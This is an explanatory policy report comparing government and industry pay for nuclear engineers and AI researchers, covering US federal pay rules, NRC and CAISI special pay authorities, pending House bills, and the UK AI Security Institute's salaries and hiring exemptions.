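# Government pay and the competition with industry for AI and nuclear experts

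## How government technical pay is set, and how far industry pays above it

Government agencies that license nuclear power plants or test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models need staff who understand the technology roughly as well as the firms do. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, licenses and inspects civilian reactors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models, in part for risks to national security, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work for the British government. All three compete with private firms for specialists, but public pay rules keep them from matching the best-paying firms. An agency can seek powers to pay more, rely on the appeal of its mission, move the work to a body with its own pay scale, or hire a contracted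 laboratory. Which options make sense depends first on the size of the pay gap, which is very different for nuclear engineers and AI researchers.

The NRC recruits from a mature industry. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nuclear Engineers* handbook page, updated in August 2026, about 16,600 people held nuclear engineering jobs in the United States in 2025. Nuclear power generators employed 21 percent of them, research and development firms 20 percent, the federal government 17 percent and engineering services firms 15 percent. The bureau expects almost no growth in these jobs by 2035, and about 800 openings a year, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. The federal government is therefore one of the large employers in a small, static market, where pay is mostly salary, bonus and retirement contributions.

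CAISI, an AI testing institute, recruits in a younger job market. It wants people who can build or evaluate frontier models, and the firms that employ them pay much of their compensation in equity (shares or rights to shares in the company). Because a government has no shares to offer, even an agency free to set any salary would be competing with a form of pay it cannot provide.

### How a federal salary is built up

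A grade from 1 to 15 and a step from 1 to 10 determine a salary on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay table. Personnel specialists assign each job a grade based on the difficulty and responsibility of its duties, and an engineer normally needs a promotion to reach a higher one. Within a grade, an employee moves up the steps mainly with time. The first three increases come a year apart, the next three come two years apart and the last three come three years apart, so going from the bottom of a grade to the top takes 18 years.

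The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-GS* gives a base salary of $107,446 for an engineer at grade 14, step 1. The government adds locality pay, a percentage meant to reflect what other employers in the same area pay. In and around Washington it is 33.94 percent, which brings the salary to $143,913, as listed in the agency's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. Eighteen years later, at step 10, the same engineer would earn $187,093, not counting any general pay rises.

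General pay rises come once a year, usually by order of the President. The Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) gives the latest as 1.0 percent, with locality pay percentages unchanged from 2025. They range from 17.06 to 46.34 across 58 pay areas.

Finally, federal law caps General Schedule salaries, including locality pay, at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the five-level scale for senior political appointees. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists level IV at $197,200 and level I, the highest, at $253,100. Congress has repeatedly frozen the pay that many of these appointees receive, but the published rates still rise, and the cap rises with them. Career managers in the Senior Executive Service and a small class of senior scientists and specialists have a higher limit of $228,000, or $209,600 if their agency lacks a certified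 system for appraising performance, but they get no locality pay. Bonuses and special pay authorities can raise some people's pay above these limits, but they have limits of their own.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs its own personnel system, but its General Grade scale follows the General Schedule closely. In the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which covers the Dallas area, the top three steps of grade 15 are all capped at $197,200. Resident inspectors, the engineers the agency stations permanently at reactor sites, have a separate NRC schedule.

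CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), replaced grades and steps with broad pay bands. According to a NIST page archived in 2008, the purpose was to simplify job classification, link pay to performance ratings on a six-level scale, and give line managers more authority. Scientists and engineers have five bands. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* table for 2026 matches band III to grades 11 and 12, band IV to grades 13 and 14, and band V to grade 15. In Washington, band IV runs from $121,785 to $187,093 and band V from $169,279 to $197,200. Managers have more freedom to start a strong recruit partway up the range, and nobody has to wait three years for a step, but the top of the range is no higher because NIST applies the same ceiling.

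NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice from December 2025, lists a CAISI opening for an AI Research Scientist in bands IV and V, based in Washington or San Francisco, at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. In the pay tables, the lower figure is the 2025 Washington minimum for band IV, and the upper one is the 2025 ceiling. CAISI has also advertised for a Member of Technical Staff under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency appoint qualified people without the usual rating and ranking. To hire at band V for that job, NIST asks for a year of experience, equivalent to grade 14, that includes designing AI research methods or software systems and leading technical teams. Someone with that experience starts no more than about $28,000 below the highest salary the scale allows.

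### Pay compression

Pay compression occurs when salaries bunch near a ceiling, so that promotion or added skill brings little or no raise. Grade 15 in Washington is a clear example. The middle column below shows the 2026 base salary multiplied by 1.3394, as the ordinary rule requires, and the right-hand column shows what the employee receives.

| Grade 15, Washington, 2026 | Salary without the ceiling | Salary paid |
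|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | $191,850 | $191,850 |
| Step 6 | $197,493 | $197,200 |
| Step 7 | $203,136 | $197,200 |
| Step 8 | $208,779 | $197,200 |
| Step 9 | $214,422 | $197,200 |
| Step 10 | $220,065 | $197,200 |

The ceiling reduces an employee's salary by $293 at step 6 and by $22,865 at step 10, about a tenth of the salary the formula would otherwise produce. Moving from step 6 to step 10 takes eleven years, and during that time the employee's pay rises only when the ceiling does.

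The effect is stronger where locality pay is higher. The top rate, 46.34 percent, applies in the San Francisco Bay Area, one of the two places where CAISI offered its research post. There the ceiling limits pay from step 3 of grade 15 upward and at steps 9 and 10 of grade 14, so an employee at either of those grade 14 steps gets no raise on promotion to grade 15. Where locality pay is lowest, at 17.06 percent, step 10 of grade 15 comes to about $192,300 and the ceiling affects nobody on the General Schedule. Compression is therefore mainly a problem in expensive cities, where the NRC has its headquarters and most AI researchers live.

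The pay ceiling also affects supervisors. NIST normally allows a supervisor to earn somewhat more than the ordinary maximum for the band, up to about 6 percent more in band III. In band V, however, the extra ranges for supervisors and for division chiefs outside the Senior Executive Service both start and end at $197,200, so a senior scientist who takes charge of a division may receive no extra salary. The most senior technical specialists at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar limit in 2025. *NRC Senior Level Service (SLS) Pay Bands* shows that base salaries from $159,801 to $195,200 all become $207,500 in Washington, because that group's ceiling is level III of the Executive Schedule, slightly higher than the ceiling at NIST.

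### The gap across the whole federal workforce

The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) is the best general measure of how federal pay compares with private pay. It compares federal civilians with private employees of similar education, occupation, experience, location, employer size and other traits. It measures what each employer spent per hour on wages and on benefits such as health insurance, pensions and paid leave, and adds the two to get total compensation. The percentages give the federal figure relative to the private one.

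| Highest education | Wages | Benefits | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +17% | +88% | +40% |
| Bachelor's degree | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Professional degree or doctorate | −29% | +1% | −22% |

For staff with a master's degree, wages were 17 percent lower in government, and total compensation was also somewhat lower. Federal pay therefore compares well with private pay for less educated staff but badly for the most educated, whom a technical regulator needs. The gap had widened since the office's previous study, which covered 2011 to 2015, mainly because Congress and the President allowed smaller pay rises than private employers gave. The office also found that wages varied less in government than in the private sector, and suggested that limits on managers' pay and on rewards for the best performers may be part of the reason.

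Estimates of the pay gap depend heavily on the method. The Congressional Budget Office, which compares similar people, found that federal wages, excluding benefits, were 10 percent lower than private wages across all levels of education, or 4 percent lower without the adjustment for employer size. The Federal Salary Council, an advisory body, compares similar jobs and puts the gap at 27 percent, according to a guest on Federal News Network. The Congressional Budget Office doubts that matching by detailed occupation compares equivalent workers. Federal staff tend to move into higher positions faster, so matching by job may compare them with private workers who have more experience. Comparing similar people, however, cannot adjust for ability or drive, and an agency trying to hire a particular expert cares about what that expert could earn elsewhere, not the average for people with the same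 degree.

### Nuclear engineers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes median salaries for nuclear engineers by industry, most recently for May 2025. It has no separate category for firms that design and build reactors, and the closest is probably engineering services. The research and development category likely includes some of the laboratories that contractors run for the Department of Energy.

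Salary comparisons omit benefits, which are larger in the federal government. The Congressional Budget Office's hourly averages imply that benefits for someone with a bachelor's degree, the usual entry qualification in nuclear engineering, cost the government about $32 an hour and a large private firm about $22. That is roughly $66,000 and $47,000 over a year of 2,080 paid hours. Adding these amounts to the median salaries gives a rough estimate of total compensation, and the ratios compare each industry with the federal government.

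| Employer of nuclear engineers | Median salary, May 2025 | Ratio to federal salary | Estimated total compensation | Ratio to federal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $118,440 | 1.00 | $184,000 | 1.00 |
| Nuclear power generation | $134,250 | 1.13 | $181,000 | 0.98 |
| Engineering services | $136,400 | 1.15 | $183,000 | 0.99 |
| Research and development services | $146,760 | 1.24 | $193,000 | 1.05 |

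Power companies pay the median nuclear engineer a salary 13 percent higher than the federal government does, but total compensation is about the same once benefits are included. The second comparison is approximate because it assumes that nuclear firms offer the benefits of an average large employer, and utilities may well offer better ones. It also counts paid leave in both salary and benefits, which makes government compensation look slightly better. The bureau's wage figures omit overtime and year-end bonuses. The salary gap seems real but modest, and the gap in total compensation is probably between zero and about 10 percent.

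The salary gap may not describe the NRC well, because the federal figure covers all government nuclear engineers, including those who work on naval propulsion. Pay also varies by location. In May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nuclear engineers earned an average of $104,210 in the Norfolk area of Virginia, a centre of naval shipbuilding, and $152,060 in the Washington area, where the NRC has its headquarters. The national average in electric power was $125,140. Both area figures mix public and private employers, so they are weak evidence about any one agency, but the 2026 federal pay table also shows high pay in Washington. A grade 14 engineer there starts at $143,913, above the median at a nuclear power generator. However, many reactors are in much cheaper places, which offsets part of that advantage, and a grade 14 engineer usually has more experience than the median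 utility engineer.

The NRC does fall behind at the top of the profession. The best-paid tenth of nuclear engineers earned more than $196,290 in May 2025, almost exactly the General Schedule ceiling. An agency under that ceiling can offer competitive salaries to most nuclear engineers but not to the most highly paid, such as a leading specialist in fuel behaviour whom several reactor developers want to hire. The NRC also employs mechanical and electrical engineers, whose national median salaries of $104,110 and $125,040 are lower than that of nuclear engineers, though many more industries compete for them.

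### AI researchers

In AI, the federal pay ceiling is far below the private-sector median. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, cited a median of more than $500,000 a year for software engineers at AI companies. The figure comes from Levels.fyi, which collects pay reports from employees and normally includes salary, bonus and stock in its totals. An income of $500,000 is 2.6 times the top of CAISI's advertised pay range and 4.1 times the bottom.

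This is weaker evidence than the nuclear figures. Employees who report their pay to a website are not a random sample, and Mahmood, whose brief argues for more federal AI hiring, has reason to stress the gap. The median covers software engineers of every level, while CAISI advertised for research scientists, whose market value may be higher. Mahmood also gives no split between salary and stock, which matters because the government pays only in cash. If half of the $500,000 were salary, salary alone would be about 1.3 times the top of CAISI's range. That gap is not much larger than the one between federal nuclear engineers and research firms, and stock and bonuses would account for most of the rest. A higher salary share would raise the ratio, up to 2.6 if the whole amount were salary.

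Benefits change the pay comparison less for AI experts than for nuclear engineers. The Congressional Budget Office found that benefits for people with doctorates or professional degrees cost federal and private employers about the same, around $35 an hour or $72,000 a year. Adding that amount to both salaries brings the AI firm's total to about $572,000 and the total at the top of CAISI's range to about $267,000, a ratio of 2.1. At the bottom of the range, the ratio is close to 3. The Congressional Budget Office's 22 percent shortfall for the most educated staff would be a poor guide here because its figures exclude stock options. The office judged that the benefits it left out cost less, on average, than those it counted, which is reasonable for the economy as a whole but almost certainly wrong for AI firms.

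There is little evidence on the size of equity awards, and it tends to concern extreme cases. Mahmood repeats press reports that Meta offered packages of up to $1.5 billion to recruits for its superintelligence group, and that over 80 percent of staff at the chip designer Nvidia have become millionaires. The first report concerns a handful of people, and an agency cannot work out from either what it would have to offer a typical evaluator. Nvidia employees grew rich mostly because the share price rose after they received their stock, which no salary scale can reproduce. The cost to a government of matching the firms is a separate question, and depends heavily on which researchers it needs.

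### Pensions, security, hours and risk

The pension is the largest reason federal benefits cost more, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and its value to an employee depends on how long that person stays. Federal staff also receive a larger share of their pay after retirement than private staff do, and the office notes that many workers value deferred pay less than wages. The basic federal pension vests only after five years of civilian service, but the Member of Technical Staff notice for CAISI recruits allows NIST to extend the appointment to four years without a new competition. A researcher who returns to industry after one such term leaves without the pension unless they have enough other federal service, whereas an NRC engineer who stays for twenty years gets its full value. For that researcher, the $72,000 benefits figure is too high, and the true ratio is closer to 2.6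 than to 2.1.

Federal jobs have traditionally been more secure than most private ones, and many people accept lower pay in return. This advantage was probably larger in 2022, the year of the Congressional Budget Office's data, than it is now. According to CAISI's notice, a new employee may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. Researchers with offers from several AI firms may not care much about job security anyway.

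Annual pay figures also don't account for differences in hours. If an engineer works 55 hours a week for $500,000 a year and a CAISI scientist works 40 for $195,200, the engineer earns about $175 an hour and the scientist about $94. The engineer's pay is then about 2.6 times the scientist's per year, but 1.9 times per hour. These hours are illustrative rather than taken from a survey, and some government staff also work long weeks.

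Equity carries risk, and employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares when they want. A $500,000 package that is half shares is worth $375,000, or 1.9 times the top of CAISI's range, to someone who values each dollar of shares at fifty cents in cash. It is worth $750,000, or 3.8 times the top of the range, to someone who expects the shares to double. Many researchers at frontier AI firms are probably optimistic about their firm's future, so the higher figure may be closer to their own valuation.

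Joining the government can also affect equity a researcher already holds. Federal ethics rules restrict employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and Mahmood reports that industry experts hesitate to join partly because they would have to sell most of their stock in technology companies. CAISI's technical staff must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. A researcher who sells several years of shares in a fast-growing firm could lose more in future growth than the difference in annual pay.

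## The case for higher pay inside the agency

The most direct way to narrow the pay gap is to let an agency pay more than the normal scale allows. Supporters argue that government needs its own experts to judge whether a reactor design is safe or whether an AI model could help an attacker, because otherwise it would have to rely on the firms' own assessments. Those experts have other offers, and some would take a government job at $210,000 but not at $180,000. Raising pay across the civil service to attract them would be wasteful, because the Congressional Budget Office found that less educated federal staff already earn more than similar private employees. Congress can instead raise the pay limit for a limited number of posts without changing the rest of the scale.

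Politicians of both parties make this argument, though they want the experts for somewhat different purposes. Representative Rob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat who sponsored the latest NRC pay bill, presents it as a safety measure. His office says the agency has lost 400 expert staff since January 2025, and he accuses the Trump administration of attacking the independence of nuclear safety regulation. Republicans put more weight on licensing reactors quickly. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports that Bob Latta, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, backed the pay bill at a July 2026 committee session as a way to fix a gap in an earlier law, alongside several bills to shorten licensing. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, had proposed higher NRC pay in 2023. LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, summarizes her bill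 as a response to "insufficient compensation and recruitment" at the agency.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the AI bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363. He introduced it on June 18 with Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and three other Republicans. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) also supports higher pay. Its *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) argues that even the top ordinary federal rate, $253,100, has fallen behind what private employers pay for certain exceptional skills.

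### What the NRC could do before 2024

The NRC had unusual freedom in hiring long before the recent laws. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to hire without regard to the civil service laws, and it kept the exemption in 1974 when it created the NRC to take over part of the commission's work. *New Nuclear Requires New Hiring at the NRC* (Robertson, 2024), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that, as a result, most NRC jobs are in the excepted service, the class of federal jobs that agencies may fill outside the standard competitive rules. The NRC has less freedom over pay. The Act limits scientific and technical salaries to grade 18 of the General Schedule, a grade that Congress replaced with the Senior Executive Service in 1978, and other NRC salaries must follow the General Schedule where comparable jobs exist.

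Robertson argues that the agency has underused its exemption. Its internal directives largely copy government-wide procedures, and the one on non-competitive hiring covers only part-time jobs and student programs. In 2006 the NRC asked OPM for direct-hire authority. OPM refused because that authority applies to competitive jobs, and the NRC's were already exempt. The NRC then wrote its own version, which follows OPM's restrictions on which occupations qualify. In 2023 the NRC's inspector general found that staff, managers and directors were confused about which rules applied.

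The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used its freedom to raise pay for at least one group, its resident inspectors. Under its 2025 schedule, a grade 14 inspector started at a base salary of $117,020, about 10 percent above the ordinary starting rate for that grade. The increase equals three steps, which other engineers at the grade take three years to earn. But it stayed within the structure of grades and steps and did not help specialists already near the pay ceiling.

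### The ADVANCE Act

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, lets the NRC chairman depart from that structure. It added a section to the Atomic Energy Act, now 42 U.S.C. 2201b (full text at Counsel Stack, a legal database). The section lets the chairman appoint people, set the pay of current staff, and pay bonuses. The chairman must delegate all three powers to the executive director for operations, the agency's senior career manager.

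The appointment power covers "exceptionally well-qualified" people in "covered positions". These include posts that involve highly specialized scientific, technical or other skilled work to meet a critical licensing or oversight need, and any post that the executive director finds necessary for timely, efficient and effective work. No more than 210 such appointees may serve at one time. The chairman can separately make 20 appointments a year for terms of up to four years. Robertson calculates that four years of full use would put 80 term staff alongside the 210, for a total of 290.

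Basic pay for these appointees must match their experience and qualifications and cannot exceed level III of the Executive Schedule. That limit is $209,600 in 2026, only $12,400 above the General Schedule ceiling. For most recruits, exemption from the grade system matters more than the higher ceiling. Grade 13 in Washington starts at $121,785, and under the ordinary rules an engineer who qualifies at that grade cannot earn much more than the top step without a promotion. The ADVANCE Act allows the NRC to offer the same engineer $150,000 or $200,000 if their record justifies it. The median nuclear engineer at a power company earned about $15,800 more than the median federal one in May 2025, so the NRC could close a gap of that size for nearly any recruit without exceeding the new limit.

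The power to set pay for existing staff is potentially much larger, because the law does not limit how many people it can cover. The chairman can set the salary of anyone in a covered position without regard to General Schedule grades and rates, no matter when the person joined. Salaries are again capped at level III and must match experience and qualifications. Since the executive director can designate positions as covered, the law would allow the NRC to raise pay for a large part of its non-executive staff, if it had the money and wanted to. So far it has made little use of these powers.

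A recruit can also receive a one-time bonus of up to $25,000 on joining, and an employee with exceptional performance can receive up to $25,000, subject to a general federal limit on total yearly pay. Nobody can receive the performance bonus more than once in five years, and a recruit who took the joining bonus must wait more than a year for it. Someone on a four-year term could earn $209,600 a year and collect both bonuses, for a total of about $888,000 at 2026 rates. Four years at the General Schedule ceiling would bring about $789,000. For someone who could already earn the ceiling, the Act can therefore add at most about $25,000 a year, or 13 percent.

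Two of the law's four specific grounds for the performance bonus cover work on "timely and efficient" licensing reviews. The others cover resolving novel regulatory problems and improving the agency's processes, and the chairman may add more. The list will appeal to lawmakers who want faster licensing, but perhaps not to those who want a tougher regulator. An engineer who finds a fault that delays an application would have to rely on one of the broader grounds. The licensing work must enable the safe use of nuclear technology, so the bonus need not reward haste, but the executive director has wide discretion.

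The appointment and pay-setting powers end on September 30, 2034, or on September 30, 2039 if the NRC certifies that it still needs them. Until then, the NRC must report every year in its budget request on how it uses the powers, how many people they cover, and how many term appointees leave early. People whose salaries the agency has already set under the law will keep those salaries after the powers end.

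### Pay for NRC executives

The ADVANCE Act bars the chairman from using any of these powers for the Senior Executive Service, the career managers who run the NRC's divisions and offices. Congress may have wanted to concentrate money on technical staff, but the bar created a new kind of pay compression. A specialist on $209,600 who receives a $25,000 bonus earns $234,600 that year. The division head above that specialist can earn at most $228,000 in basic pay, or $209,600 if the agency lacks a certified appraisal system. Executives can also receive performance awards, so the specialist will not always earn more, but specialists have little financial reason to accept a management job.

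Menendez introduced the *NRC Staff Pay Alignment Act* (2026), H.R. 9614, in the House on July 9 to fix this. The House's June discussion draft would let the chairman pay career executives up to 110 percent of the highest basic rate for their service within the NRC. The draft put the 110 in brackets, which usually means that drafters have not settled a number, but the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's November summary confirms a 10 percent increase. At 2026 rates, the new limit would be $250,800 with a certified appraisal system and $230,560 without one. A specialist at the ADVANCE Act limit could then gain up to $41,200 in basic pay on promotion with a certified system, instead of $18,400, and up to about $21,000 without one, instead of nothing.

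The power in the draft is optional, and it would raise the salary limit without itself raising anyone's pay. It would apply to career executives regardless of when they were appointed, but not to political appointees, and would expire on the same dates as the ADVANCE Act powers. Nuclear News' *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills* (2026) described the bill as a way to help the agency compete with private nuclear employers. That description is probably too broad. A higher executive limit could help the NRC keep experienced managers and make promotion worthwhile, but it would do little directly for the engineers and inspectors that power companies recruit.

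### Higher pay for AI evaluators

CAISI already has direct-hire authority for its technical posts, which lets it skip the rating and ranking of applicants. This saves time, which matters to a small unit whose candidates may have private offers with short deadlines. However, scientists hired this way are still subject to the NIST salary ceiling of $197,200.

Obernolte's bill would lift that ceiling for a few people. It would write CAISI into law under a slightly different name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the committee vote, would also let the Secretary of Commerce hire "critical technical experts" for scientific, engineering and professional jobs regardless of the usual laws on appointment, classification and pay. Their basic pay could go as high as the Vice President's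 salary (section 104 of title 3 of the US Code), which is a little over $290,000 on the published scale for 2026, about $93,000 above the present ceiling. The Secretary could appoint no more than 15 people in this way, and the section would expire five years after enactment.

The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, criticized the limit of 15. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment to remove it at the June committee session, then withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know the right number. Cybersecurity Dive describes a wider House AI bill that would also let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the traditional government limits. Unlike the narrower bill, it would override some state AI laws, a provision that civil society and labor groups have opposed.

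Critical position pay, which already exists, has a higher maximum than any of these bills would allow. Congress created it in 1990, in 5 U.S.C. 5377, for mission-critical posts that need exceptionally qualified people. An agency asks OPM to approve a higher rate for a particular position, and OPM can approve up to level I of the Executive Schedule, $253,100 in 2026. Only the President can approve more, as President Trump did in 2026. OPM says his is the first administration to seek and obtain such approval. His memorandum allows basic pay of up to $400,000 in as many as 400 positions, half of the 800 that the statute permits across the government.

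Those 400 positions are for investment, engineering, financial and legal specialists who work on programs to expand American capacity in critical minerals and other strategic supply chains. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is among the agencies that can use them. OPM mentions semiconductors as one of the industries concerned, so a Commerce employee who negotiates investments in chip factories might qualify, but a scientist who tests AI models for CAISI would not. For the scientist's position, the department could ask OPM for the ordinary critical rate of up to $253,100. Going higher would require the President to approve a further use of the power.

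### What has become law

The table is current as of early December 2026. The dollar amounts are limits on basic pay, and few of the people concerned would reach them.

| Power | Who could receive it | Number of people | Limit in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act appointments | NRC specialists | 210 at a time, plus 20 four-year posts a year | $209,600 | Law since July 2024 |
| ADVANCE Act pay-setting | NRC staff already in covered positions | No limit | $209,600 | Law since July 2024 |
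| H.R. 9614 | NRC career executives | No limit | $250,800 or $230,560 | House passage, November 2026 |
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI technical experts | 15 | About $290,000 | House committee approval, June 2026 |
| Critical position pay, ordinary rate | Mission-critical posts that OPM approves | 800 across government | $253,100 | Law since 1990 |
| Critical position pay, higher rate | Staff of minerals and supply-chain investment programs | 400 of the 800 | $400,000 | In force since 2026 |

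*House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reported that the House passed H.R. 9614 in the week of November 9. The bill then needed the Senate's agreement. Also in November, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, welcomed the addition of several nuclear bills to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large package on permits for energy projects. According to Contractor, a trade magazine, the House approved the package on December 1 by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to the President. It is unclear whether the pay bill was one of the additions. H.R. 9363 won a unanimous committee vote on June 25, but there is no sign that Congress had enacted it by early December. So at the end of 2026 the NRC had a working special pay authority, while CAISI had a faster way to hire people but no new power of its own to pay them more.

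### Resentment among colleagues

Staff on the normal scale may resent a newcomer who earns much more for similar work, and some may leave. An agency could lose two experienced engineers for every specialist it attracts, which would defeat the purpose of the higher pay. The objection is serious, especially where long-serving staff train the recruits. Federal pay tables are public, so colleagues can guess each other's salaries fairly well.

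The law lets the NRC chairman raise the pay of existing staff in covered positions as well as that of recruits, and apply the same test of experience and qualifications to both. If a recruit from a reactor company receives $190,000, an inspector of equal standing with fifteen years at the agency can receive it too. Resentment among existing staff would then come mainly from the agency choosing to use its appointment power without its pay-setting power, which it can avoid.

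CAISI would find it harder. Under H.R. 9363, fifteen experts could earn up to about $290,000, while the bill would leave their colleagues capped at $197,200. In a small team, the fifteen would often do much the same work as those colleagues. Removing the limit of fifteen, as Obernolte proposed, would reduce the problem, because the agency could then move its strongest existing staff to the higher rates too. Managers could also reserve the expert posts for visibly different jobs, such as leading an evaluation program, but that would exclude the outstanding hands-on researchers the power seems designed to attract. Agencies that have used special pay scales for longer are better placed to say how much resentment they cause in practice.

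### Cost

The direct cost of paying a few specialists more is small. If the NRC filled all 290 special posts and paid each person $15,800 more than it otherwise would, the extra pay would cost about $4.6 million a year, and one-time joining bonuses would add at most $7.3 million. The NRC recovers its budget largely through fees on the companies it regulates, so the industry would bear most of this cost rather than taxpayers. Companies may object to higher fees, though a licensing delay can cost a reactor developer far more. Paying fifteen CAISI experts the Vice President's rate instead of the present ceiling would cost about $1.4 million more a year. CAISI has no comparable fee income and depends on a small appropriation from Congress, so even that amount would leave less for its other needs.

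Even the presidential program is modest in cost for a government that is investing heavily in supply chains. Paying 400 people $400,000 each instead of $197,200 would add about $81 million a year.

These totals understate the cost per expert gained, because the agency also pays more to people who would have come or stayed anyway. Suppose the NRC gives $15,800 a year to 20 engineers, four of whom would otherwise have left. The raises cost $316,000 a year, or $79,000 for each engineer who stays because of them. That is five times the individual raise, though it may still be worthwhile, since a replacement needs years to learn the work. The cost per engineer retained depends most on the share who would have stayed anyway, which an agency rarely knows in advance. Giving the same raise to a thousand existing staff to address resentment would cost $15.8 million a year, and many of them would have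 had no plans to leave.

### Ceilings still below AI firms' offers

All of these limits are well below the $500,000 median that Mahmood cites for software engineers at AI companies. A researcher offered that much would earn 61 percent less at NIST's ceiling, 42 percent less at the Vice President's salary, and 20 percent less at $400,000. None of these public salaries would attract someone who wants the most money, and the top researchers at frontier firms earn far more than the median. Opponents can fairly ask why Congress should create an exception to the civil service pay rules that still leaves the government outbid.

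Supporters only need higher pay to attract people who would accept a pay cut, but not one of 61 percent. They don't need the government to outbid industry. Such people probably exist, since CAISI has hired technical staff under the present ceiling and some people have likely turned it down over money. A limit of $290,000 could also match the cash salary at many firms. If half of the engineer's $500,000 at the firm is salary, a government expert at the top rate would earn $40,000 more in salary. The bill could therefore remove much of the cash gap but leave the equity gap in place.

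The objection is much weaker for nuclear engineers. The ADVANCE Act limit of $209,600, with a $25,000 bonus in some years, lets the NRC compete for some of the best-paid tenth of the profession, so the legal ceiling is unlikely to be the agency's main obstacle from now on.

The critical-minerals program suggests a way around the equity gap for AI experts. In that program, OPM combines $400,000 salaries with an arrangement, first used for a technology recruitment program called Tech Force, that lets people take leave from a private employer and become full-time federal employees while keeping their deferred compensation. An investment banker can do this fairly easily if the work does not affect the bank. But an AI researcher on leave from a frontier firm would have a financial interest in the models that CAISI evaluates. The agency would have to keep the researcher away from that firm's models,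 and probably its rivals' models too, which might rule out most of the job.

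## The case for relying on mission, access and short service

If legislators would not accept salaries that match AI firms' offers, a government may do better to compete on something other than pay. Advocates argue that enough experts will take a large pay cut for a few years if the work matters, gives them access they could not get elsewhere, and lets them start quickly. The agency gets people with current knowledge of the technology, and their pay cut ends when they leave. Britain's AISI is the best test of the argument, because it has hired senior researchers from leading AI firms on civil service terms.

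### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance. Only the base counts toward the pension, and AISI contributes 28.97 percent of it. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 notice to technical researchers, lists five levels. The last column below applies the pension rate to each base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
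|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

A level 7 researcher costs AISI £166,613 a year in salary and pension. If the allowance counted toward the pension, AISI's pension contribution would be £42,007 instead of £21,613. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so promotion to level 7, the top level, raises a researcher's total salary by at least £10,000 but adds nothing to the pension.

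The top salary has not changed since 2025, but more of it is now base pay. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of an AISI advertisement from that year, gives a base of £68,770, an allowance of £76,230 and a pension contribution of £19,923. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. A level 7 researcher therefore receives £1,690 a year more in pension contributions but the same salary, although prices have risen.

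At $1.35 to the pound, £145,000 is about $196,000, almost the same as the top of CAISI's advertised range. It is small beside private pay in London. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the company's UK arm spent an average of about £2.3 million per employee that year, including share awards. But AISI does not rely on mission alone. The allowance almost doubles a senior researcher's base salary, and AISI places these posts outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data staff. Its record therefore shows what mission and access can do alongside a substantial pay supplement, which is a weaker claim than some advocates make.

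### Hiring without open competition

British law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs on merit, through fair and open competition. AI firms hire much faster. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), people in this field expect to go from application to their first day in about a week. The commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, says AISI raised this problem with it in 2024.

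Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the commission exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent department argued that the team had to work quickly and that the rest of government lacked the skills. The commission then piloted Class Approvals, which let AISI make a small number of appointments of an agreed type under agreed conditions, without justifying each one from scratch.

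The approvals waived open competition, but AISI still had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, stay within the agreed types of role, and report regularly to the commission, which monitors how AISI uses the power. The commission was satisfied enough to increase the department's allowance of exceptions, and has since extended the method to other organizations.

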